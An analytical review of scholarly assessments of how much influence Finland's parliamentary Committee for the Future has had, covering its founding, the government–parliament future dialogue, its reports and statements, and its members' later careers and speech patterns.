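# How Much Influence Does Finland's Committee for the Future Have? The Scholarly Assessments

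## What the Committee is and how its influence has been studied

The Committee for the Future (in Finnish, *tulevaisuusvaliokunta*) is a standing committee of the Eduskunta, Finland's single-chamber parliament of 200 members. Its 17 MPs study long-term questions, from population ageing to new technology, and do not process bills. The Eduskunta set it up as a temporary body in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Several other parliaments have since created committees modelled on it, and it is a large part of why Finland is known abroad for foresight, the organised study of possible long-term developments for use in present decisions.

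Whether the Committee has made Finnish politics more far-sighted is harder to establish, and only a handful of scholars have tried. They agree on the main points. The Committee is well established, and no party or rival committee has much reason to abolish it. Its effect is mostly indirect and depends on ministers, officials or MPs taking up its ideas elsewhere. The political scientists Koskimaa and Raunio (2020) reach this conclusion in *Encouraging a longer time horizon* and add that the influence is difficult to measure. The only effect anyone has measured is small. In *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?*, Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025) found that Committee members speaking in the plenary say about one more future-focused sentence in every 300 than other MPs do.

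### Why a parliament might want such a committee

Political short-termism, or political myopia, is the tendency of elected politicians to favour present benefits over later ones. The usual explanation is that they want to be re-elected. Finnish MPs face the voters every four years, and a policy that costs money now but brings benefits only after fifteen years gives them little to show at the next election. Lack of time makes the problem worse. Government bills fill the agendas of ordinary committees, and Arter (2000), in *The Model for Parliaments in the Future?*, quotes the Committee's complaint that routine and often highly detailed law-making had overshadowed deliberation about the future. A committee that handles no bills gives some MPs time for that deliberation, but it does not change the election calendar or the incentives it creates.

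Most countries leave foresight to the executive, but Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, give several reasons why MPs should also do it. Opposition parties get a say in what the country prepares for, and the government has to explain its long-term plans to MPs. MPs who learn about a subject on a foresight committee can also take that knowledge to other posts, including ministerial ones.

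### The founding

Eero Paloheimo of the Greens and Martti Tiuri of the conservative National Coalition did most of the work that led to the Committee. Both MPs had been academics at the University of Technology in Helsinki and had written books about the future. Paloheimo entered the Eduskunta in 1987, told the media that politics was too short-sighted, and spent five years canvassing nearly every other MP in person. By 1992 he had a record 167 signatures for a private member's bill, just over the five-sixths of the chamber needed to amend the constitution within a single parliament.

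Paloheimo wanted the constitution to require each incoming government to present its plans for the long-term future to the Eduskunta, alongside its ordinary programme. The bill did not propose a committee. The Constitutional Law Committee rejected the idea in September 1992. As Arter recounts, its members feared that a term with several governments would produce several reports, and that a report written straight after coalition talks would be a poor one. They also thought it constitutionally exceptional to make a government report on plans beyond its own term, although getting governments to do so was close to Paloheimo's purpose. Tiuri then proposed a compromise that left the constitution alone but required the government to consider binding rules for a report at least once per electoral term. The Eduskunta adopted it by 96 votes to 54.

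The idea came at a favourable time. The collapse of the Soviet Union had helped push Finland into its worst recession, and the government had applied for membership of the European Union three months before the bill. The first government report arrived in autumn 1993 and needed a response, and on 28 October the Eduskunta gave that job to a special committee. The Committee therefore began as a by-product of a reporting duty. The Eduskunta did not re-form it at the start of the 1995 term, a delay that Arter attributes to reluctance among civil servants. It re-formed the Committee in February 1996, with help from the Speaker, Riitta Uosukainen, and gave it the added task of assessing new technology.

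The Constitutional Law Committee voted 13 to 4 against making the Committee for the Future permanent, and several party leaders also opposed the change. On 13 December 1999, the full Eduskunta overrode them in a free vote, 96 to 73. Esko Aho, whose government had written the first report on the future, voted against permanent status.

Opponents in the plenary debate argued that the future is every committee's business, and the Centre Party MP Johannes Leppänen warned against letting one committee monopolise it. Lawyers on the Constitutional Law Committee objected that a body which prepares no legislation does not do the work of a real standing committee. Eero Akaan-Penttilä of the National Coalition said that the other committees had gained nothing from the Committee's expertise, since nobody had to consult it. Maria-Kaisa Aula, a former member, thought that the Committee took up too much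 time and involved too much talking, and that it could continue as a temporary body.

Supporters answered the lawyers by pointing out that the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Grand Committee, which handles European affairs, hardly prepare legislation either, and that the legal experts parliament consulted had found no constitutional obstacle. They told those who wanted to leave the future to the sectoral committees that narrow remits kept MPs from seeing the wider picture. They also mentioned the Committee's reputation abroad and argued that nobody would take it seriously while it remained temporary. Kyösti Karjula of the Centre Party went further, arguing that permanent committees mostly deal with bills that civil servants have prepared, and that a permanent Committee for the Future would let parliament set its own agenda.

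Supporters answered the legal point well but the practical one less well. They did not show that other committees had used the Committee's work, and Arter concludes that most speakers thought the Eduskunta was not getting the most out of it. The vote secured the Committee's existence but did not give it bills to consider or a right to be heard on them.

### The Committee today

The formal duties have grown only a little since then. The Parliament of Finland's page *Committee for the Future* lists the main task as preparing the Eduskunta's reply to the Government Report on the Future, which each government presents at least once per term. This exchange is the core of what Finns call the future dialogue. The Prime Minister is the Committee's counterpart in the cabinet. Since 2017 the Committee has also received the government's report on Agenda 2030, the United Nations programme for sustainable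 development. It gives statements to other committees and examines technological development. But the page describes the Committee's own projects, which are studies on subjects its members choose, as its "most important efforts".

The Committee has modest resources. Koskimaa and Raunio reported that it had a staff of four in 2020, the same number as several ordinary committees, and a research budget of around €70,000 a year. Eduskunta's *Valiokuntaopas* (2019), a guide to the Committee's work, lists €12,000 for research in 2019 and €92,000 in each of the next three years, an average of €72,000. The Committee also has a permanent expert from the futures research centre at the University of Turku.

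The routine was much the same in 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 the plenary took up the first part of the current Government Report on the Future, with scenarios for 2045, and the Speaker's Council proposed sending it to the Committee, as Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 99/2025 rd* (2025) records. The Committee, chaired by Anna Kontula of the Left Alliance, had the report on its agenda on 19 November. Nine members answered the roll call that morning, too few for a quorum, according to Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 44/2025 vp* (2025), though one meeting is weak evidence about attendance in general. The Committee also continues its own projects. One group of members published a report in 2025 on social media and the digital lives of children and families, and the Committee released it as an audiobook in October 2026, according to Demokraatti's *Eduskunnan tulevaisuusvaliokunta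 julkaisi äänikirjan lasten ja nuorten digiarjesta* (2026).

In a June 2026 memo to the Speaker's Council, Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan vireillepano-oikeus* (2026), the Committee's secretariat asked for a larger change, the right to put matters before the Eduskunta on the Committee's own initiative. Eduskunta committees generally lack this right. The Audit Committee and the Intelligence Oversight Committee have it because oversight depends on being able to act unprompted, and the secretariat argued that the same is true of foresight. It also reported that the plenary takes up the Committee's business only six times in a four-year term.

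### How it differs from an ordinary committee

A bill must go through an ordinary Eduskunta committee before it can become law. The government sends the bill and sets the timetable. The committee hears evidence behind closed doors, largely from interest groups, and then reports to the plenary. Members follow the party line and divide mainly between government and opposition.

The Committee for the Future has no bills or budget to scrutinise, so it can set its own pace. Koskimaa and Raunio report that a newly appointed Committee usually spends more than six months hearing experts and deliberating before it settles its agenda for the term. It calls more academics than other committees do, holds open seminars and workshops, and has tried consulting citizens online. Its members also argue with the experts at hearings, which the MP Kimmo Kiljunen compared to an academic seminar. In other committees,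 the experts speak, answer a few questions and leave before the real discussion starts.

Members and scholars describe the Committee's style as non-partisan, which is broadly fair but not always true. Its first report, in 1994, required almost two hundred votes and drew six dissenting statements. Members split evenly on a passage that tied development aid to population programmes, and a coin toss decided the vote in the chair's favour. Arter also found the usual left-right tensions over globalisation and the welfare state in the later 1990s. The calmer tone is probably due partly to the low stakes, since the Committee's reports are not binding.

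### Four things that "influence" could mean

Claims about the Committee's influence are hard to compare because people mean different things by influence. In the most demanding sense, it means that a bill would have read differently without the Committee. Arter explains why this is hard to establish. Even if Finnish laws of the late 1990s gave more weight to the environment than those of the recession years, other changes could explain the difference. By then, ministries had to write strategies covering about two decades, the Greens had been in the cabinet since 1995, Finland had signed international environmental commitments, and there was more money. Arter judges it impossible to credit the Committee directly.

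Influence could also mean a change in the government's plans, such as a new item in a government programme or a different theme for the next Report on the Future. The Committee at least has a channel for this kind of influence, since it deals regularly with the Prime Minister's Office. But Finland is a small country, and Arter observed that the Committee and the cabinet use largely the same network of experts. An idea that appears first in a Committee report and later in a government programme may therefore have reached both from the same source, so the order of events is weak evidence that the Committee caused the change.

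The effect that members mention most readily is a change in how MPs think. Self-selection makes this effect hard to measure. MPs who already care about long-term questions are the most likely to ask for a seat, so a member who talks about the future more than colleagues do may have done so before joining. Hanretty and Koskimaa addressed this problem by comparing the same people before, during and after their service.

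Lastly, the Committee may have changed the foresight system, the network of ministries, research institutes, regional authorities and associations that produces information about the future for Finnish decision-makers. Koskimaa and Raunio are most confident on this point, and think it rather unlikely that the system would have emerged and lasted as it has without a mandate from parliament. Their judgement is reasonable, but parts of the network are older than the Committee. Tutkas, a society of researchers and MPs, dates from 1970 and the Finnish Society for Futures Studies from 1980, and Tiuri chaired Tutkas before the Committee existed. The Committee may therefore be as much a product of the network as a cause of it. A better foresight system also does not necessarily lead to better policy. Koskimaa and Raunio concede in the same article that the Committee's effect on policy is hard to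 separate from the network's, and the network's from the ordinary work of the ministries.

### The studies and their sources

The literature is small. Arter surveyed and interviewed members around the time the Committee became permanent. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020) examine whether the Committee has undergone institutionalisation, the process by which a body gains settled ways of working, recognition from others and the ability to last. In *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* (2023), they compare it with similar bodies abroad, and their 2024 article sets out the mechanisms by which a future committee could affect policy. *Advancing Future-Orientation in Policymaking*, by Koskimaa and Rapeli, covers Finnish elites and institutions more widely. Of these studies, only Hanretty and Koskimaa's study of speeches measures statistically what members do. Koskimaa co-wrote every study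 here except Arter's, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

Much of what Koskimaa and Raunio report rests on interviews. For the 2020 article, they held 14 semi-structured interviews in spring 2019, about 17 hours in all, and promised the interviewees anonymity. Six interviewees were current or former members or chairs of the Committee, seven were current or former senior figures in the Eduskunta's administration, and one came from the Prime Minister's Office. The questions covered the Committee's tasks, working practices, political effect and development over time. Koskimaa and Raunio combined the answers with parliamentary documents, many of which they coded as numbers to track the Committee's output over the years.

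The 2024 article draws on 18 interviews, totaling a little over 22 hours, conducted from 2019 to 2021 with the same kinds of people. The two sets of interviews probably overlap, given their dates and the small difference in hours, so the later article is better read as an extension of the earlier one than as a separate test. Koskimaa and Raunio did not apply strict coding rules to this material, and they state that they are not trying to measure the Committee's effect on policy.

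Koskimaa and Raunio chose interviewees who knew the Committee well, which is a better way to find out how it works than whether it matters. Most had worked in the Committee or close to it, and the 2020 list of interviewees has no category for MPs who never served on it, chairs of other committees, or ministers who might have ignored its reports. People who have worked with the Committee have some reason to think well of it, so their favourable claims, such as that a particular report found its way into a government programme, need support from other sources. Their admissions about its limits are easier to believe, and they made many. They said that the Committee is no place to go for political influence in the traditional sense, and that even very good reports sometimes have no effect at all.

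## Influence through reports, resolutions and statements

The Committee writes replies to the government, statements to other committees and its own studies. Only the replies contain anything that the government has to answer.

### The future dialogue

The Prime Minister and the cabinet start the exchange by picking a theme, which they usually announce around the same time as the government programme. The Prime Minister's Office directs the drafting. Past themes include the ageing population (2004), a carbon-neutral future (2009), sustainable growth (2013) and the future of work (2017 and 2018). The Committee can push for a theme in its reply to the previous government or through its regular contact with the Prime Minister's Office. Koskimaa and Raunio report that it has sometimes succeeded, but the government decides how far to follow its suggestions.

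Successes of this kind are hard to confirm. In 2001 the Committee asked the government to consider its proposals on working life when preparing the next Report on the Future and the accompanying population-policy report (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta 2001). The 2004 report was about population, but the request reads as though the government had already planned a population report, so the Committee was probably trying to influence the contents of a report whose theme it had not chosen.

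The government's report reaches the Eduskunta around the middle of the term. By then the Committee usually knows roughly what the report will cover. In autumn 2011 it made sustainable growth one of its four areas of study, partly to be ready for the government's report on that subject. The Committee's staff explained this in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, where members of a European network of technology assessment bodies describe their own work. Once the report arrives, the Committee hears dozens of experts and writes a reply of about the same length, which can run to well over a hundred pages. If members find the report too narrow, they add subjects it left out.

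The reply also contains resolutions. Once the plenary approves them, they become the Eduskunta's general instructions to the government, which has to explain in its annual reports how it has responded. A resolution stays in force until the Committee closes it, even after an election. A new government may therefore have to report on requests that an earlier Eduskunta made to a government of rival parties.

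The Committee usually submits its reply at the very end of the term, when the plenary has more pressing business and MPs get little time to debate a long and complicated document. It has sometimes replied earlier. It replied to the 2004 report in 2005, about halfway through the term, with the help of a background memo by Tiihonen and Kuusi (2005), *Menossa mukana*, and to the first part of the report on the future of work in 2017, two years before the next election. One advantage of replying late is that the Committee can suggest a theme to the next government just before that government takes office.

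The resolutions are also often vague. Koskimaa and Raunio cite a 2007 evaluation by the Prime Minister's Office, which found that resolutions tended to be abstract and to spread responsibility over several ministries. This made them hard to carry out and monitor. For example, if a resolution asked for better preparation for an ageing society, the finance, health and employment ministries could each regard it as mainly someone else's job. Koskimaa and Raunio suggest that the vagueness may come from compromises between parties or from the breadth of the themes.

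The same evaluation found the dialogue relevant and worth strengthening. The Prime Minister's Office runs the government's side of the dialogue, so the evaluation's praise is weaker evidence than its complaint about the resolutions. In a later and more critical study for the same office, *Miten edistää hallituksen ja eduskunnan välistä tulevaisuusdialogia?*, Dufva and Ahlqvist (2015) wrote that the process behind the government's report had stayed fairly closed. The government had tried to open it up in 2013 by collecting citizens' views online, but the drafters could not fit these views smoothly into the rest of the material. Criticism of one section, whose preparation the philosopher Pekka Himanen had led, then partly drew attention away from the report's contents. Dufva and Ahlqvist concluded that Finland had plenty of knowledge about the future but that it was difficult to get people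 to use it at the right time.

### What a resolution can compel

Koskimaa and Raunio wrote in 2020 that the resolutions work "at best" as general guidelines, but in their 2024 article they call them "binding". The Committee for the Future took the stronger view in its *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021), where it wrote that the resolutions "also bind the following governments".

These descriptions are compatible if "binding" refers to the duty to respond. An approved resolution obliges the government and its successors to keep reporting on the matter, but not to introduce a bill, spend money or achieve a particular result. Ordinary committees attach similar recommendations to their reports. According to Raunio's *Committees in the Finnish Eduskunta*, they normally use these to ask or require the government to look into a question or monitor how a law is working. Koskimaa and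 Raunio mention no penalty for a government that reports little progress, and they point out that a government can legitimately ignore the Committee's advice and pursue policies that suit its own supporters.

A resolution can therefore keep a subject on the agenda and make ministers account for what they have done about it. Vague wording weakens even this influence, because a ministry can list almost any related project as its response. For this sort of reason, the Committee has taken an interest in the reporting procedure. In a statement to the Constitutional Law Committee, it treated the development of the government's annual report as a strategic question about the Eduskunta's power and how effectively it uses that power (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta, 2007).

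### Statements to other committees

The Committee for the Future can give statements to other committees on matters they are handling. It gave 82 from 2000 to 2018, about 4.3 a year. The average for all Eduskunta committees was 19.6 a year between 2009 and 2017. The Committee for the Future averaged only five a year over the similar period of 2010–2018, even with a rise at the end of the decade. Only one of the 82 statements dealt with legislation, and the rest concerned budgets and various government reports.

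A high count is not necessarily a sign of influence. Raunio reports that all the committees together wrote about 69 statements a year until 1994 and 306 a year from 1995 to 2018. The number rose when Finland joined the European Union, because the Grand Committee routinely bases its positions on statements from the specialised committees, so much of the gap may reflect routine EU business. The single statement on legislation is more informative, since commenting on bills is the most direct way for one committee to influence another's work, and the Committee has largely chosen not to do it. Koskimaa and Raunio's interviewees called statements a minor and even time-consuming task that "merely serves the Eduskunta's formal process".

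The short timetable may be part of the reason. On 30 May 2007 the Eduskunta sent the government's spending limits for 2008–2011 to the Finance Committee and gave other committees until 8 June to comment. The Committee for the Future heard a Ministry of Finance official and economists from research institutes, then commented in *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan lausunto 1/2007 vp* (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta, 2007). The subject was very important, but the Committee had only nine days and prefers to deliberate for months.

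The Committee worked at a slower pace on its 2021 statement about the European Commission's first strategic foresight report. It heard nine experts and received written comments from others. The experts included Paloheimo, who had started the campaign that led to the Committee, and Jyrki Katainen, a former chair. The Committee made many proposals, such as adding futures education to school curricula across the EU, and then formally concluded that it agreed with the Finnish government's position.

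Some of the experts asked whether other committees and the government were paying enough attention to the work of the Committee for the Future. In reply, the Committee cited its studies and statements on recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic, which it had begun producing by May 2020 without being asked. It did not name any decision that this work had changed, and said the results would benefit everyone more if it had "a more formal role and assignment".

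### Own projects and their readers

The Committee puts most of its effort into its own projects. It produced 76 publications from 2000 to 2018, on subjects from nanotechnology to municipal democracy. Output rose from about two publications a year in 2000–2004 to 7.6 a year in 2010–2014, then fell to just over four. The average length rose from about 60 pages to 135 over the whole period. The research budget did not grow, so Koskimaa and Raunio think the Committee relied on outside help from its networks and crowdsourcing to produce more.

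Few MPs have time to read reports of this length. Interviewees said that the reports rarely get much attention in the Eduskunta, partly because they are hard to connect to anything else on its agenda. They also said that the reports are too long and general for the media. In 2013 the Committee's staff told EPTA that a topical debate was the only way to bring their own projects before the full Eduskunta, which they called "problematic". They wanted the right to submit reports on subjects of their own choosing. The secretariat was still asking for much the same right in its memo of June 2026.

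Interviewees thought that the reports had more readers in the ministries. One said that this mattered more than public recognition, because ministries prepare policy. This is reasonable, but there is little evidence that ministry officials read the reports. Neither the 2020 nor the 2024 article draws on interviews with officials from the ministries of education or health, for example, who could have said whether they read the reports and what they did with them.

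The Committee's publications have difficulty reaching the people who could act on them, a problem that one of its own projects dealt with. *On the sources of knowledge of the future* (Ahvenharju, Pouru et al., 2020) mapped nearly 90 international foresight reports, analysed 20 of them closely and sorted the 430 phenomena found there into 37 topics. Citing this work in 2021, the Committee said that foresight reports had anticipated risks such as pandemics and data breaches quite well, but that the knowledge had not reached the people who could have acted on it.

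### Ideas that turned up in government programmes

Interviewees told Koskimaa and Raunio that ideas from Committee reports on social welfare reform, digital education and population development later appeared in government programmes. A government programme is the coalition's agreed plan for its term, so an idea that gets into one has a real chance of becoming policy. Koskimaa and Raunio present this as their interviewees' view and do not compare the reports with the programmes.

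The ideas may also have come from the ministries, which since the early 2000s have published their own reviews of future problems before each election to influence the negotiations over the next government programme. Interviewees are also more likely to remember the reports that seemed to succeed, and nobody has counted how many of the 76 publications had no visible effect. Some interviewees added that effects may appear only years later, which makes it even harder to show that a report failed.

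The Committee's staff told EPTA that the Committee's report "A Caring, Encouraging and Creative Finland" went into the government programme "almost complete with name". The programme of Matti Vanhanen's second government, *Pääministeri Matti Vanhasen II hallituksen ohjelma* (2007), opens under a heading that translates as "A Responsible, Caring and Encouraging Finland". Two of the three adjectives match, which is probably not a coincidence.

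The match is evidence only of borrowed language. The Committee's report was an appraisal of the information society, whereas the programme uses the words for the coalition's general values. Katainen, who chaired the Committee from 2003 to 2007, led one of the governing parties, so he could have brought the phrase into the programme without anyone else reading the report. Showing that the government also borrowed policies would require comparing the report's proposals with the measures in the programme, ideally using drafts from the negotiations.

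### Three ways a future committee could matter

From the Finnish case, Koskimaa and Raunio draw three mechanisms by which a future committee could affect policymaking.

The Committee can widen the foresight network. When the executive does all the foresight, it tends to consult the same institutes and companies about the current government's concerns. A committee can choose other subjects, and researchers and associations can work with it without siding with a party. The Committee can also help the network last. One interviewee contrasted Finland with Sweden, where new governments have usually stopped their predecessors' foresight projects and moved the money elsewhere.

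The dialogue can also make the government's foresight more accountable. The most convincing example is a change in procedure. In its reply to the report by Juha Sipilä's government, the Committee asked for the ministries to have more say in preparing future reports. By 2021 the ministries were jointly producing the first part of the next report without political guidance, and the government was to choose themes from it for the second part. This closely matches the Committee's request, but the Prime Minister's Office had been drawing the ministries' foresight work together since 2007 and might have made the change anyway.

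The remaining mechanism is citizen participation. In 2013 the Committee used an online platform to collect the public's views for a new law on off-road traffic, and it later combined online participation with expert hearings for a report on the future of the welfare state. It is more open than other Eduskunta committees. Raunio reports that Eduskunta committees held 10,246 meetings in 2008–2014, of which 44 were public, and that the Committee for the Future organised 15 of these.

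This is the weakest of the three routes to policy, though. Koskimaa and Raunio do not say what the consultation changed in the off-road traffic law, and they acknowledge that the Committee's low publicity limits its connection with the public. Interviewees for the 2020 article said that some of the Committee's experiments had attracted ridicule and that people did not consider them suitable for ordinary committees.

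### Would the foresight system have developed without the Committee?

Koskimaa and Raunio doubt that the foresight system would have developed as far without the Committee, "at least in terms of coherence, openness and transparency". But they concede that the Committee's direct effects on policy have been "selective at best". Both could be true, since the Committee may have helped build a system that governments then made little use of.

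The claim about the system is hard to test because the government's duty to report on the future could also explain the result. The Eduskunta asked for a report before it created the Committee, and only the Eduskunta can end the requirement. That duty might have kept the Prime Minister's Office and the ministries working on foresight even if an ordinary committee had written the replies. The remark about Sweden does not settle the matter, because Finland had both a reporting duty and a committee, while Swedish foresight depended on the executive.

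*Kansallinen ennakointi Suomessa 2020*, a national assessment by Pouru, Minkkinen and colleagues (2020), provides partial evidence on how much influence the Committee has. It draws on 15 interviews, three workshops and a 2019 questionnaire, which went to 176 organisations and received 78 answers. When organisations named their main partners in foresight work, regional councils came first with 25 mentions, and Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund, had 21. The Committee was not among the partners with at least ten mentions. It was also not among the six with the highest scores for linking other organisations to one another, a list that included the Prime Minister's Office.

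The Committee does not seem to be at the centre of this system, but the survey has limits. More than a quarter of the answers came from regional bodies, which have little reason to work with a parliamentary committee. Pouru and colleagues warn that the number of ties does not show how important each tie is. They describe the Committee as a significant actor and one of the system's best-known institutions. They also cite Jonathan Boston, a scholar of long-term governance, who regards the Finnish model's direct link to politicians, through the government's report and the Committee, as an exceptional strength.

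Participants in Pouru and colleagues' study praised the quality and quantity of Finnish foresight, but described the information as scattered and said that organisations sometimes duplicated one another's work. A 2014 reform, part of the government's own work on its Report on the Future, had brought people together through regular events but had not achieved its aim of giving foresight a stronger role in decisions.

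The ministries' answers help to explain why. Only one of the 13 ministry responses described foresight as a core activity, while four put it at the margins. Across the whole survey, 92 per cent of respondents thought it important or very important to carry foresight better into political decisions, as one would expect from people who work on foresight. To tie foresight to national decisions, Pouru and colleagues recommended a council of state secretaries for long-term policy, an assessment of each government programme's future effects, a standard way of including the future in major policy documents, and four cabinet sessions a year on long-term questions. All of these would operate inside the government. That emphasis is unsurprising, since the government commissioned the assessment, but it suggests that the researchers did not see the Committee as the main way to close the gap between foresight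 and political decisions.

Demos Helsinki, the think tank that helped carry out the 2020 assessment, complains in *Kohti pitkäjänteistä hallintoa* (2024) that foresight often serves short-term interests and looks no more than a decade ahead.

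## Influence through the members

The Committee could have influence through its members even if nobody else reads its reports. MPs might use what they learn on the Committee in another committee, the party group, the plenary or eventually the cabinet, and so change a decision there. Koskimaa and Raunio give the example of an MP who learns about the environmental crisis on the Committee and brings that knowledge to the Finance Committee.

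The example is hypothetical. For it to happen, the MP would have to learn something new, still think it important when the budget comes up, and persuade colleagues who have other priorities. There is reasonable evidence that members learn from serving on the committee and some evidence that serving changes how they talk, but very little about whether it affects their later decisions.

### What members say they learn

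In January 2000, just after the vote to make the Committee permanent, Arter sent a questionnaire to its 17 regular members. Twelve replied (70.6 per cent), so each respondent accounts for about eight percentage points in the results.

Asked in an open question whether membership had brought any personal benefits, two-thirds of the members mentioned greater expertise or new knowledge. A Social Democrat who had recently joined called the Committee "a lifeline". Another member told Arter that she "felt so dumb" in her first term as an MP, when the pieces of legislation did not seem to fit together, but that she could now see the wider picture. Two other newcomers had noticed no benefit yet, and one of them later left.

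Members also thought the Committee was doing its job. In the same survey, 73 per cent said it had been very or reasonably successful in bringing a long-term perspective to parliamentary decisions, and nearly 82 per cent said the same about stirring public debate. (These percentages fit eight and nine people out of eleven, so one respondent probably skipped the questions.) But the members were judging their own work, and all but one of them, who was absent, had just voted to make the Committee permanent. Arter remarks that MPs outside the Committee would doubtless have seen it differently. The members seem to have known this, since none of them thought other MPs gave the Committee high status. They divided evenly between "low" and "middle-ranking", with one person circling both.

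The answers about learning are more convincing than the answers about success, because an MP can tell fairly well whether the Committee's hearings and projects taught them anything but can't easily tell whether that work changed parliament. Even so, the answers about learning are self-reports, and nobody tested what the members knew before and after.

The time members spent on the Committee suggests moderate commitment. They averaged 6.3 hours a week, and a quarter spent ten or more. A young Conservative spent four hours on it and ten on the education committee. Longer-serving members tended to spend less time, and the original members reported three to four hours. They may have needed less preparation or lost some of their enthusiasm, but a survey of 12 people cannot show which.

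### Taking the knowledge elsewhere

Every member of the Committee also sits on at least one other committee, where they can use what they learn. But this second role also limits how much they can learn. Matti Vanhanen, a Centre Party MP who later became prime minister, told Arter that the Committee's work could not grow much more because MPs wanted to keep their seats on the regular committees.

Tarja Filatov, then the Committee's deputy chair, told Arter that "the committee itself has not done so much", but that its members had contributed significantly, mainly in these other roles. Her view of the Committee is easy to believe because she had a reason to say the opposite. Arter quotes no example of the members' contributions, though he thinks nothing in the questionnaire contradicts her claim about them.

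The Committee's technology assessments in the late 1990s offered a more organised way to pass on knowledge. Each assessment had a steering group of six to eight MPs, usually half of them from other committees. For a study of plant gene technology in food production, the Committee invited the committees responsible for agriculture and forestry, the environment and the economy. The environment committee's representative was very active. MPs are more likely to remember a study they helped to direct than one they received as a finished report. This arrangement did not satisfy the Committee's critics in the 1999 debate.

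The knowledge is hard to trace any further because committee meetings are closed, so outsiders cannot hear whether a member brings up something learned on the Committee for the Future. Members follow the party line, so the MP in Koskimaa and Raunio's example would probably have to win over the party group before changing anything in the budget, and an MP from a governing party might have to win over the coalition partners too. What happens inside party groups may matter most here, but none of the studies covers it.

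Arter describes one of the parliament's public plenary debates in detail. On 23 February 2000 the Committee asked the Speaker for a topical debate in March on the future of work, the Committee's main theme for the term. It gave MPs background documents and held a briefing the day before the debate. Committee members made up over 60 per cent of the speakers but held less than nine per cent of the seats in the chamber. Arter suggests that this may be a sign of opinion leadership. It could also mean that few other MPs wanted to discuss the subject, even after a briefing. If members were leading opinion, we would expect non-members to use their arguments, and a count of speakers does not measure that.

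### Members who became prime minister

Members who reached the cabinet have had the best chance to act on what they learned on the Committee. Koskimaa and Raunio reported in 2020 that four of the six prime ministers appointed since 2000 had been members. Their interviewees gave considerable weight to the idea that the Committee raises future leaders.

It would be fairer to compare the prime ministers with other senior politicians of the same generation, such as party leaders who never led a government, than with the Eduskunta as a whole, where the committee has 17 of the 200 seats. The committee's membership changes from term to term, and politicians who become prime minister have often been in parliament long enough to have had several chances to join. Koskimaa and Raunio do not compare the prime ministers with other senior politicians. With only six prime ministers, the share who had served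 on the committee would have dropped from four out of six to half if one of the four had joined a different committee.

Jyrki Katainen of the National Coalition provides the strongest testimony. He became party leader while chairing the Committee and was prime minister from 2011 to 2014. At the Committee's 25th anniversary celebration, he said that his two terms there had "left a powerful mark" on him and significantly affected his political priorities in later posts. Speakers tend to be generous at anniversaries, but most parliamentary committees cannot cite a similar statement from a former prime minister. Two MPs who had served on the Committee with Katainen were also in his cabinet. The Committee's staff told EPTA that the ex-members in that government included the finance minister, Jutta Urpilainen, and the interior minister, Päivi Räsänen, who were also party leaders.

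Juha Sipilä of the Centre Party rose faster. He entered parliament in 2011, became party leader in 2012, sat on the Committee until 2014 and became prime minister in 2015. According to Koskimaa and Raunio, as prime minister he started policies on themes he had worked on in the Committee. Interviewees for their 2024 article said that both he and Katainen had brought more strategic, long-term planning into the government's work. The same article describes a thirty-year shift in Finnish government towards such planning, so other prime ministers might have done much the same.

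Koskimaa and Raunio do not name Sipilä's themes, but policy experiments may have been one of them. *An Enabling State* (Tiihonen and Hietanen, 2014) records that, in the term when he was a member, the Committee proposed that the Eduskunta require a government programme committing ministers to promote experimentation. Two years later, when Sipilä was prime minister, the Committee noted in a statement published by the Eduskunta, under the heading "Developing experiments", that the government had launched a key project. This sequence is consistent with Sipilä having brought the theme from the Committee. But resolutions still stand after an election, so a prime minister who had never sat on the Committee might also have taken up the request. Sipilä had also spent over twenty years in business, much of it running technology companies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Juha Sipilä*, and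 might have favoured experiments even if he had not served on the Committee.

### Selection or effect?

Self-selection is also a problem for the careers argument, as Sipilä's background suggests. Ambitious, future-minded MPs who join the Committee might reach high office and pursue long-term policies even if they learned nothing there.

There are good reasons to think that such selection happens. Party groups ask MPs which committees they would like and try to follow their wishes. Two-thirds of Arter's respondents had actively sought their seat. Katainen, who also wanted one, told Arter in February 2000, when he was 28, that he had been attracted by the Committee's "intellectual, value-oriented work", which his predecessor in the constituency had recommended. So he was interested in this kind of work before the Committee could have had much effect on him. The Committee's staff told EPTA that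 the Committee's success depended partly on attracting ambitious "rising stars".

The Committee's low status may help explain why so many of its former members have been successful, though this is a guess. The staff admitted that it is not one of the most sought-after committees after an election. If senior MPs prefer the finance or foreign affairs committees, more seats are left for newcomers, who may include future prime ministers.

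Selection and learning can both contribute. Katainen may have joined because he cared about long-term questions and then learned things that changed what he did about them. One way to separate the two would be to study MPs who did not choose the Committee. Koskimaa and Raunio say that parties frequently appoint members who do not want to take part, and one of Arter's respondents said that "the party decided on my place". If reluctant members also became more interested in the future, selection would be a less likely explanation, but Arter's survey is far too small to test this.

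### What members say in the plenary

Hanretty and Koskimaa address selection differently, with a before-and-after comparison. They measure each MP's temporal focus, meaning how much the MP talks about the past, the present or the future. Membership leads to one extra future-focused sentence in every 300, an effect they describe as statistically significant but modest.

Two studies of English-speaking parliaments show how to build such a measure. In Hanretty and Hussain's *Sentences From the House of Commons Annotated for Temporal Focus, 1979-2023*, two researchers independently labelled almost 4,000 sentences as past, present or future, then agreed on a final label for each. In *Term lengths and legislators' temporal focus*, Leslie and Hanretty trained a language model on 3,900 hand-labelled Commons sentences and used it to estimate the focus of every sentence in the Australian Senate's debates.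 They averaged the results for each senator on each sitting day, giving longer sentences more weight.

The labels do not measure far-sightedness. Under Hanretty and Hussain's rules, the future starts the next day, so a sentence about next week counts as much as one about 2050. A 1995 remark that calves "will still face 11-hour journeys" is labelled future, but Geoffrey Howe's 1989 suggestion that the Soviet Union should cut its weapons to NATO levels is labelled present, because a recommendation alone does not qualify as future. An MP who urges the government to prepare for rising seas could therefore score lower than one who says when a bus service will start. The Finnish rules must differ somewhat, since Finnish has no separate future tense and researchers cannot simply look for words like "will".

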